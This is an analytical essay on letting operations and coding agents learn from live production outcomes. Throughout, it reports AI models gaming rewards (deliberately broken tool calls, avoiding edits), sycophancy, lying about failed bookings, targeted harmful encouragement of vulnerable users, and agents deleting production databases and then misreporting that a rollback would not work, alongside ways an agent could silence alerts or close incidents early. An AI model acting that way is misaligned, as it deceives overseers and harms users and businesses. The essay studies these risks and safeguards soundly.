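Several conditions may also combine to cause an outage, and each action changes the evidence available for later decisions, according to *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run online services. Suppose the memory leak and a slow database are both making checkout fail, and either one is enough to keep the alert firing. The agent rolls back the release and nothing seems to change. Ten minutes later a colleague repairs the database, and the alert clears.

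A reward based on the alert's state just after each action counts the rollback as a failure, although the outage couldn't have ended without it. If the colleague had acted first, the rollback would have received all the credit, so the score depends on the order in which they happened to work. Scoring the agent on the whole incident doesn't fix this either, because the agent then gets credit for the colleague's repair.

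Some repairs, such as a restart during a memory leak, only hide the fault. This is sensible during an outage, because customers need the service back before anyone has time to diagnose the fault, but rewarding the agent for clearing the alert teaches it to stop there. *Causely* (2026) proposes checking whether an action targets the component where the failure started. An action aimed further along the chain may suppress the symptoms and leave the defect in place. This check requires a correct diagnosis, which a cleared alert doesn't provide.

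Microsoft handled this partly with a rule. If a server fails repeatedly within a short time, the system must move its customers elsewhere, whatever the model recommends, and people inspect the machine. The rule catches faults that reboots had been hiding, and it works because repeated failures are easy to count.

### Composer's two ways around a bad score

An agent can also learn to cause a misleading signal itself. In reward hacking, it raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Cursor saw two cases of this while training Composer on its users' reactions.

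Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's Composer model learned to make broken tool calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call, which seems reasonable because a malformed call shows little about the model's coding. In a policy gradient, however, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, so Composer could avoid a negative score by breaking a call. Cursor now counts those calls as failures.

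In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. A good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, so no single question looked like cheating. But the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The model would have edited less and less if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through its monitoring and changed the reward.

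Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit every part of the product that feeds the reward. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and react when it isn't, which alerts developers to the hack. Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, a model that raises it must be a better model.

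Real users can expose cheating only if they can see it and somebody measures their reaction. Users no doubt found Composer's extra questions annoying, but their annoyance did not lower its reward. Cursor's engineers found the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

An on-call agent would have many opportunities of this kind. It could raise the threshold at which an alert fires, mark an incident as resolved too early, or block all traffic from the region where checkout is failing. Blocking the traffic would lower the error rate because the customers getting errors could no longer reach the shop.

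### Why ChatGPT's flattering update passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

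Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and decided to release the update.

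The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Roughly 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update was likely to do well in the A/B test, because the test measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a model trained to earn approval will usually earn more of it. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but they missed this fault because nobody had written one that would detect it.

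The episode doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. It shows what can happen when developers train on users' reactions, but the update was a release that experts had tested before launch, as offline review is meant to work, rather than live learning in the strict sense. Offline tests catch faults that someone has anticipated, and a new reward can produce unexpected ones. The problem became clear only when the public used the model, which gives some support to Cursor's view of real users.

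OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

It's unclear how much the ratings were to blame. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, which confounds OpenAI's own diagnosis. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, the stage where models learn from people's preferences between answers. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. But those models learned from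 prepared datasets, whereas GPT-4o's update used ratings from the product's own users.

How strongly preference data favors agreeable answers seems to depend on its source. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers to the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset rated by paid workers, 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. Much of this was harmless, because agreeing with a correct claim is the right thing to do. But when the user's moral or personal claim was wrong, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the diverse dataset. Chatbot Arena's public votes are the closest of the three to production feedback, and in those cases they rewarded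 flattery more than the other two sources did.

### Hearts and farewells at Meta

A year earlier, Meta had shown in a live product how both problems can combine. Users of its chatbot could mark an answer with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as a training signal because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back in the second week. They trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart and used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, with at least a million prompts for each.

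| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even to users who had typed only gibberish. People often leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. A good conversation had produced both the farewell and the heart, much as mild severity produced both the restart and the cleared alert in the earlier example. Training reinforced farewells as if they had caused the hearts, so the model produced more of them.

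Before this, the heart predictor had been tested on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of hearts. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts. Once it did, the predictor still correctly forecast that hearts would increase, but the connection between hearts and good answers weakened. A measure can therefore work well for comparing agents and still be unsafe to train on.

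Han and colleagues controlled the problem mainly by reducing the weight. At 0.1, the model said "bye" more often but didn't repeat itself. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness. They could see the loss in helpfulness only because they had a helpfulness score that didn't come from users' reactions.

### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that training on user feedback can produce behaviour that most users never see. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been through safety training, on ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version, marked those with especially good or bad ratings, trained the model on them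 and began again.

In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and rated the model lower when it admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as to take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them, so the model learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

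In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded bad advice. Even when those users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from what the conversation revealed about their character. It gave them harmful encouragement and behaved properly with everyone else. An average over all users would barely show the harmful behaviour, and on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity the model did no worse than before training.

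The remedies did not work well. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

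All of this happened with simulated users whom the researchers had designed to be exploitable, and with models that are small by today's standards, though similar effects appeared in a second family of models. Real users might penalize a false booking once they reached the airport, but by then their rating would already be in the training data. This limits Cursor's argument, because the reward counts only the problems that users notice and report in time.

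An on-call agent might find similar weak spots. If the monitoring for 2% of a company's services checked only whether a program was running, the agent could learn to restart those services whatever was wrong with them. Its overall record would still look excellent if it learned to diagnose all the others carefully.

More recent work suggests that training can make a model more responsive to whatever it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and used invented documents to change what each believed its grader rewarded. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late version broke an explicit promise in 87% of trials when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the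 task, and in 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Outsiders can also manipulate the training signal. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to put false information into the answers a model gave everyone.

### Which signals hold up

The signals differ in how easily something else moves them, and in how easily the agent could move them without doing the work.

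| Signal | What else moves it | How an agent could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The alert clears | Time, or other people's repairs | Silence the alert, or keep restarting |
| Minutes to recovery | The kind of fault | Close incidents early |
| Ratings and hearts | The user's mood, or the end of a chat | Flatter, or say goodbye |
| Edits that users keep | A change of plan | Avoid difficult edits |
| Interruptions to customers' machines, with repairs assigned by chance | Little, as chance evens out other causes | Few ways, if it can only pick from a fixed list |

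Narya's signal is the most trustworthy of these. Servers were assigned repairs at random, some got none, and Microsoft counted the interruptions that customers experienced. Narya could choose only from a short list of repairs, none of which let it alter the recorded count. An agent with a command line has far more freedom, as the attack on Incident-Arena's grader showed, so its developers would have to collect the signal from somewhere the agent can't reach. For checkout, that might mean a separate system that places test orders through the following day.

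Developers also need to score every case, since Composer exploited cases that Cursor discarded. And they need at least one measure that they never train on. Zhang and colleagues chose repairs to reduce downtime but tracked interruptions separately, because a policy could reduce one while increasing the other. If Cursor had rewarded Composer for editing more often, the editing rate would no longer have been an independent warning.

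Training an agent to raise its ratings causes problems, but ratings can still help people find out what went wrong. A thumbs-down usually means that something did, as OpenAI notes, and a reviewer can look for the reason.

Companies that repair thousands of similar servers can meet these conditions. They are harder to meet for outages, which are rare and seldom alike. Several people usually work on each outage, and the agent needs broad access to be useful. To learn whether restarting works better than rolling back, a company would have to choose between them at random while customers waited, knowing that about half of the outages would get the worse repair.

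## What trial and error costs on a live system

Choosing between a restart and a rollback at random is a form of exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. An agent that learns from outcomes has to explore, because it sees no outcome for an action it never takes. Suppose again that restarts end 60% of checkout outages and rollbacks end 90%, but the agent has only ever tried restarts. If it always repeats what has worked best so far, it will keep restarting and never learn that rollbacks work better.

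Gazi and colleagues describe several rules for exploring. The simplest picks the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. Posterior sampling is more selective. It picks each action with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best, so the agent soon stops trying hopeless ones. A language model explores even without such a rule, because it chooses its actions partly by chance. If the checkout agent gives a rollback a 20% probability, it will roll back in about one incident in five.

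All of these rules sometimes pick an action that is worse than the best one available. Researchers call the resulting loss regret. Write $r^*_t$ for the average reward that the best policy would earn at decision $t$, and $r_t$ for the learner's average reward. Regret is the difference between them, added up over $T$ decisions:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r^*_t - r_t).$$

If the agent splits 20 outages evenly between restarts and rollbacks, it will end about 15 of them, while an agent that always rolled back would end 18. The three additional failures leave customers unable to pay while somebody tries something else, whereas in a computer game they would only lose points.

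Gazi and colleagues point out that nobody can measure regret in a real deployment, because that would require knowing how well the best policy would have performed. They also warn that methods with good long-run guarantees can perform very badly at the start, when they have little data. Users may leave before the decisions improve. If a health app sends too many badly chosen prompts, its users may delete it, and then it can no longer help them or learn from them.

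### Trials, errors and harm

The expected cost of learning is the number of trials, times the error rate, times the harm per error:

$$\text{cost} = N \times p \times h.$$

For a code suggestion, $h$ is tiny. A test that can detect a one-point difference takes 30,000 suggestions. If users reject 75% of them and each rejection wastes one second, the test takes up 22,500 seconds of their time, or a little over six hours, spread over thousands of programmers.

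Now suppose the agent is learning when to drain a data centre, which means sending its traffic to other data centres. Engineers do this routinely when a site is failing, but if the other sites lack spare capacity, they overload and the outage spreads. Suppose the agent tries 100 drains, 5% go wrong, and each failure cuts off a million users for ten minutes. Users lose 50 million minutes of service in total, or about 95 years. The agent made far fewer attempts than the code model and erred far less often, but its learning used up over 100,000 times as much time.

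The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. The programmers share 22,500 trivial annoyances, while the drains cause five large outages, the first of which might put a small company out of business.

### Why a rare disaster teaches too late

Suppose a clean-up command saves ten minutes of downtime in 999 uses out of 1,000, but in the other use it deletes data, which does as much harm as 20,000 minutes of downtime. On average, each use does net harm equal to about ten minutes of downtime. But an agent that tries the command 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the deletion. In that case, its record will show 100 good results, and training on them will make it more likely to run the command again.

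When the deletion happens, the training data will contain one terrible outcome among hundreds of good ones, and a single example barely changes a model's weights. Developers can give that outcome a huge penalty, but only if they thought of it beforehand. An agent with a memory could avoid repeating the disaster if it correctly recorded the cause, but in both cases the agent learns only after the company has lost its data.

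Mistakes in production can also happen too fast for anyone to stop. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider, and the deletion took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

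The deletion at PocketOS also harmed rental firms' customers, because some firms couldn't find the records of people who had come to collect their cars. The same call had deleted the backups that would normally be used to restore the data.

### The database deletion at Replit

Replit, a company that sells an AI coding agent, had a similar case in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent and had declared a code freeze, which forbids any change to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that, by Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database anyway. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

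Nothing in the report suggests that the agent deleted the database to see what would happen or because earlier outcomes had taught it to. An agent with fixed weights and no memory could have made the same mistake, so freezing an agent doesn't make its actions safe. Live learning adds to this risk by giving the agent a reason to try actions it is unsure of.

The false statement about the rollback also matters for learning, because if the agent had been writing its own notes, it might have recorded that this kind of database cannot be restored. Lemkin found the mistake only because he checked.

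Replit responded by changing what the agent could access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollbacks and a planning mode in which the agent can't touch the code. According to NDTV, Masad said the separation was meant to prevent such deletions "categorically". Retraining the agent could at best have made another deletion less likely.

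### How often current agents err

Two studies from July 2026 measured the error rate $p$ for operations work, which single disasters don't show. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) injected 302 faults into a demonstration online shop and recorded its logs, events and measurements. Language models then had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, and choose a repair and its target. A repair was valid if it matched one the researchers accepted for that incident.

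The five models that could also retrieve reference material identified the faulty service in 91.4–99.7% of incidents. When they got both the service and the type of fault right, they still chose an invalid repair 39.5–62.0% of the time. Two thirds of all the invalid plans had the wrong operation.

When a program had crashed or the network was slow, a restart was the right repair, and the models' plans were valid at least 92% of the time. When the fault lay in DNS, the system that translates a service's name into a network address, none of the plans was valid. A restart doesn't fix a DNS fault because it leaves the faulty address rule in place.

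An invalid repair isn't necessarily harmful, since a useless restart may only waste a few minutes. The list of accepted repairs was also strict. A fixed rule given the correct diagnosis chose a valid repair only 59.9% of the time, because the right action often depended on details such as which route or memory limit to change. Qi and colleagues also ran one model's 302 repairs on a live copy of the shop, and 146 were valid and restored service. But they counted a recovery only if the repair was already on the accepted list, so the test couldn't show whether any rejected repair would have worked.

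Agents can also change the wrong thing, or too much. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 routine operations tasks, such as rolling back a test release or silencing an alert. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action and the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran without asking for confirmation, and a program compared the system before and after.

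In runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or went beyond the task 55.8–67.8% of the time, depending on the model and the tool it ran in. The share of all runs was lower, 27.0–46.3%, because the agents often stopped without acting. Fu and colleagues cite the higher range as if it covered all runs.

Vague instructions caused much of the trouble. The actions were correct and stayed within the task 67.9% of the time when the instruction named the exact target, but only 8.6% of the time when it said something like "the old one". An alert is similarly vague, because "checkout is failing" doesn't tell the agent which object to change.

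The agents hardly took the potential damage into account. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread through a shared or production system. In the formula, $h$ rose but the number of attempts barely fell. The agents exceeded the task's scope most often on the systems that an on-call agent works with, in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring.

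Ji and colleagues tested small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and simulated some of the heavier tools. Stronger models make these mistakes too. In Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were among five models that changed something they shouldn't have in a quarter to a third of their failed trials. People may do far better on some of this work. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated method repaired 17.9%.

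All these agents chose the actions that looked best to them, and exploration would add actions that look worse. Supporters of live learning can fairly reply that a high error rate leaves more to learn, but customers would bear errors at the current rate while the agents learned.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Developers who still want an agent to learn live can try to lower each term of the formula, but the common safeguards all have gaps.

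| Safeguard | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Shows what an action would change without doing it | Produces no real outcome to learn from |
| Approval by a person | Stops errors that the person notices | Tired people approve almost anything |
| Undo | Reduces the harm of each error | Can't bring back missed orders or leaked data |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of errors before somebody notices | One action can be enough, as at PocketOS |
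| Small rollout | Confines an error to a few servers or users | Some faults, such as overload, appear only at full scale |
| Fixed set of safe actions | Rules out the worst errors | The agent can't learn about anything outside the set |

Approval looks like the strongest of these, but Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Still, Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for offering a more automatic mode.

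Requiring human approval also interferes with exploration. Suppose the agent rates a rollback as the best repair but proposes a restart to see how well it works. An engineer in the middle of an outage will probably refuse, so the agent will learn what the engineer prefers but not what the restart would have done.

A set of safe actions has to change with the situation, since a drain is riskier at peak times. It must also limit how far the agent can change a setting. In 57 of Incident-Arena's failed trials, the agent chose the right setting but moved it past its safe bound.

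### Google's autonomy levels and safety gateway

Google combines most of these safeguards. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by which tasks software may take over from people.

| Level | Investigates | Approves the action | Carries it out | Handles new problems that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Person |
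| 2, partial | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| 3, high | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| 4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Google treats the move from level 2 to level 3 as the critical one, because from level 3 on, nobody approves a change before it happens. Its on-call agent, AI Operator, has reached level 3 only for minor incidents.

An agent doesn't run its own commands at either level. It sends a request to a separate system called Actus, which works like this:

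1. Actus offers the agent a list of available repairs, such as draining traffic or adding capacity.
2. When the agent chooses one, Actus fills in the details and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. It does a dry run, confirms that the plan addresses an open incident and looks for other changes that might conflict with it. For a drain, Google's system also checks that the remaining servers have enough capacity.
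4. If the risk is high or production looks unusual, Actus lowers a level 3 request to level 2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
5. Actus carries out the plan and keeps checking whether it worked.

Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress, blocks new ones or withdraws level 3 permissions everywhere. Google requires that no tool be able to take down production by itself, whether a person or an agent is using it. At PocketOS, by contrast, a single call took down production.

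Google built this to make agents' actions safer, and the agent earns its permissions through offline tests. An agent that learns in production could work behind the same gateway, but the gateway would block many of the uncertain actions it could learn the most from. It could still learn which of several permitted repairs works best in each situation, as Microsoft's Narya did for servers that were about to fail.

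### A medical trial that changed as results arrived

Medicine is a high-stakes field that does learn from live cases. A conventional clinical trial randomly assigns each patient to a treatment with fixed odds, such as 50–50. In a response-adaptive trial, the odds change as results arrive, so that later patients are more likely to get the treatment that is doing better. Gazi and colleagues call such trials a mature application of reinforcement learning. A trial can also adapt by dropping a treatment.

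REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, did this during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*, it has recruited more than 13,000 patients at over 300 hospitals since 2016. One part of it tested drugs that act on the immune system in critically ill Covid-19 patients. *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19* reports how it went:

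- **25 March 2020:** The first patient joined.
- **19 November 2020:** The results for tocilizumab met the trial's statistical trigger for superiority over standard care. The trial stopped assigning patients to standard care alone.
- **9 April 2021:** A planned analysis found that tocilizumab and sarilumab were equivalent and that anakinra was inferior to them. The trial closed this whole part.

By then, 2,274 critically ill patients had joined at 133 sites in nine countries. *Tocilizumab and COVID-19* reports that tocilizumab and sarilumab improved survival at 90 days. In hindsight, exploration meant that the 418 patients who received standard care and the 378 who received anakinra got a worse treatment than the others, but stopping early spared later patients from being assigned to standard care alone.

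Several things made the risk to patients acceptable. When the trial began, doctors didn't know which treatment was best, and patients given standard care got what they would have received outside the trial. *Evaluating plasma ferritin and suPAR as treatable traits for critically ill patients* reports that the trial followed the Declaration of Helsinki and Good Clinical Practice, which call for ethical review and consent. 39 participants later withdrew their consent. Large trials also normally have an independent board that examines the interim results and can recommend stopping.

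Gazi and colleagues explain that researchers who use a learning algorithm in a clinical trial often have to fix every part of it in advance, because changing it during the trial can invalidate the results. Cursor did not have this constraint when it changed Composer's reward after finding that the model was avoiding edits.

An on-call team could copy some of this by writing down in advance which repairs it will compare, for which faults, and what result will end the comparison. Consent would be harder, since a shop's customers don't know that an agent is choosing between repairs and can't opt out. Harm can also spread in a way it doesn't in a drug trial, where one patient's bad reaction doesn't make the others ill. A bad drain can overload the neighbouring data centres and cut off every user long before the first planned analysis.

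## Whether an agent that keeps changing can be shown to be safe

Suppose a company accepts the risks of exploration and puts its on-call agent behind a gateway like Google's. The company still needs to know how often the agent does harm. It can only learn that by watching one version handle many incidents, but each update replaces that version with another.

### How much a clean record proves

An agent that has never deleted a database may be safe, or it may have had too few chances. Suppose it does harm in a share $p$ of incidents, and the incidents are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

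$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about −3. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, an agent that has handled 300 incidents without a failure probably has a failure rate below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 incidents without a failure, or about 4,700 if the agent fails once. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an agent that handles ten outages a day would still do harm about every 100 days.

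The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the incidents the agent will meet. Developers could run each of Incident-Arena's 20 tasks 150 times to get 3,000 trials, but those would mostly measure how reliably the agent handles the same 20 faults. The sample for estimating the share of new kinds of fault it would fail on is still 20, and a perfect score only puts that share below about 14%.

### A new version every five hours

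Cursor can replace its Composer model every five hours. If an on-call agent were replaced that often, each version would have little time to build a track record.

| Incidents per day | Incidents per version | What a clean record shows about that version | Time to reach 3,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | It fails less than 78% of the time | 300 days |
| 1,000, Haria's estimate for Google | About 208 | It fails less than 1.4% of the time | 3 days |

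Developers can run more trials in sandboxes. If each trial takes up to an hour, 3,000 servers could test a version in an hour, leaving four hours to use it. This is expensive, but a large company could do it. Amazon has run over 11,000 small sandboxes at once.

Testing so often also gives harmful versions more chances to pass by luck. A version that does harm once in 1,000 incidents has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the training process keeps producing versions that bad, and developers release whichever ones pass, there is an even chance that one will get through within 14 attempts. At five hours per attempt, that takes about three days.

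An agent that learns through memory changes even faster. Microsoft's on-call agent can store new lessons after every conversation, so it is rarely exactly the same agent from one incident to the next.

### When old evidence still counts

If an updated agent would have done the same thing as the old version in most incidents, developers can still use the old version's record for those incidents. The new version can only be worse in the cases where its behaviour changed.

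Suppose the old version has passed 3,000 trials without a failure, so it fails less than once in 1,000 incidents. Its developers replay 30,000 recorded alerts through both versions, which choose the same action in 98% of them. This step needs no experts, because nobody has to know the right action to see whether two actions match. Experts then check 300 of the 600 alerts where the versions differ and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, the new version fails in less than 1% of the changed cases. These are 2% of the total, so they add at most 0.2 failures per 1,000 incidents. The upper limit on the new version's failure rate is therefore about 1.2 per 1,000, and the experts checked 300 cases instead of 3,000.

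The limit rises with each update, though, and after five updates it has doubled to 2 per 1,000. Confidence in it has also fallen, because it now depends on six separate estimates. At Cursor's pace, five updates take about a day, and experts would have to check 300 cases every five hours. The method suits occasional reviewed releases much better than continuous ones.

When an agent changes, safety evidence about the parts of the system that stay the same still holds in full. Google's gateway checks that the remaining servers have spare capacity before it drains a data centre, whichever version of the agent made the request. European product law applies the same principle to modified products. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), official guidance lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. (CERRE is a think tank, and Apple and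 Microsoft were among the members that supported or advised this work.) But it's hard to name an aspect of a language model that a weight update doesn't affect.

### Four ways to drift

Several experiments have found that learning one thing can unintentionally change other behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow. It compared how most of these agents responded, before and after the changes, to requests that a safe agent should refuse.

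To study changes to weights, they tested models that invent coding tasks, solve them and train on the results. Every model gave fewer safe answers afterwards, although the researchers note that this can happen even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In two models they checked every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. Another agent lost its tendency to avoid phishing sites after training on computer use.

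In a test of how memory affects safety, a coding agent worked through a set of software bugs three times and wrote down the strategies that had helped, while its weights stayed fixed. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In the workflow case, a search program rearranged the steps a model follows to solve coding problems and kept the changes that raised the score. It settled on generating three answers and selecting one. This seemingly harmless workflow can make the agent less safe, because the selecting step tended to pick the most detailed answer, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is usually the most harmful one.

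Shao and colleagues then tried a simple remedy for each.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75%, after extra safety training |
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9%, after telling the agent to treat memories only as references |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1%, after telling the selecting step to consider safety |

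Every remedy helped, but none brought the agent back to where it had started.

The results for tools are harder to interpret. Eight models each wrote a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then faced a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. On average they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Without an earlier score for comparison, this shows that the agents' tools were often unsafe, but not that the agents became less safe.

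In one of the memory experiments, a simulated customer-service agent ran for 100 rounds and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety looked stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A test at round 50 would not have predicted the collapse. Ten questions are also very few, because even ten safe answers out of ten only put the failure rate below 26% with 95% confidence.

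### Notes from harmless work

In the memory experiments by Shao and colleagues, some of the notes contained bad lessons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether notes from harmless tasks also make agents less safe. They gave seven models a memory, without changing the weights, and let them collect experience on ordinary web and household tasks. They then measured how often the agents carried out harmful instructions.

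With one method, all the notes were written in advance and then left fixed. Across all seven models and three sets of harmful tasks, the agents obeyed more often in all 21 comparisons. With a second method, the agents kept adding notes as they worked. Their obedience rose soon after they began to reuse experience and then stayed high, with no model returning to its starting level.

The longer text in the agent's context might have caused this by itself. To check, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. This table gives the share of 100 harmful browser tasks that agents carried out:

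| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes mattered more than their length. Zhao and colleagues found that in most cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, the notes described how to complete a task but not when to stop. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents even less safe.

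Some of the changes are small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed on only five more tasks out of 100, which could be chance. A run of more than 800 steps raised one model's rate from about 52% to just over 55% on 657 cases, which is also weak evidence that the decline continues. The agreement across models and tasks is more convincing than any single figure.

The on-call agent seldom gets malicious instructions, but it can do the equivalent of refusing by leaving a service alone or waking an engineer. Notes from successful repairs would describe how to restart, roll back and drain. They would rarely record cases where the agent did nothing and the alert cleared, although doing nothing is the right response to many alerts.

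Zhao and colleagues also tried adding notes about refusals, which limited the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents then refused harmless tasks too. An on-call agent with many notes about handing over to people might wake engineers for problems it could solve. Its developers would need to measure both harmful actions and unnecessary handovers after every change to its memory.

### A cheat that spreads between agents

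Agents working in teams can pick up a bad habit without training or lasting memory. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. Their instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

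Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put the agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and marked it as accepted or rejected. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

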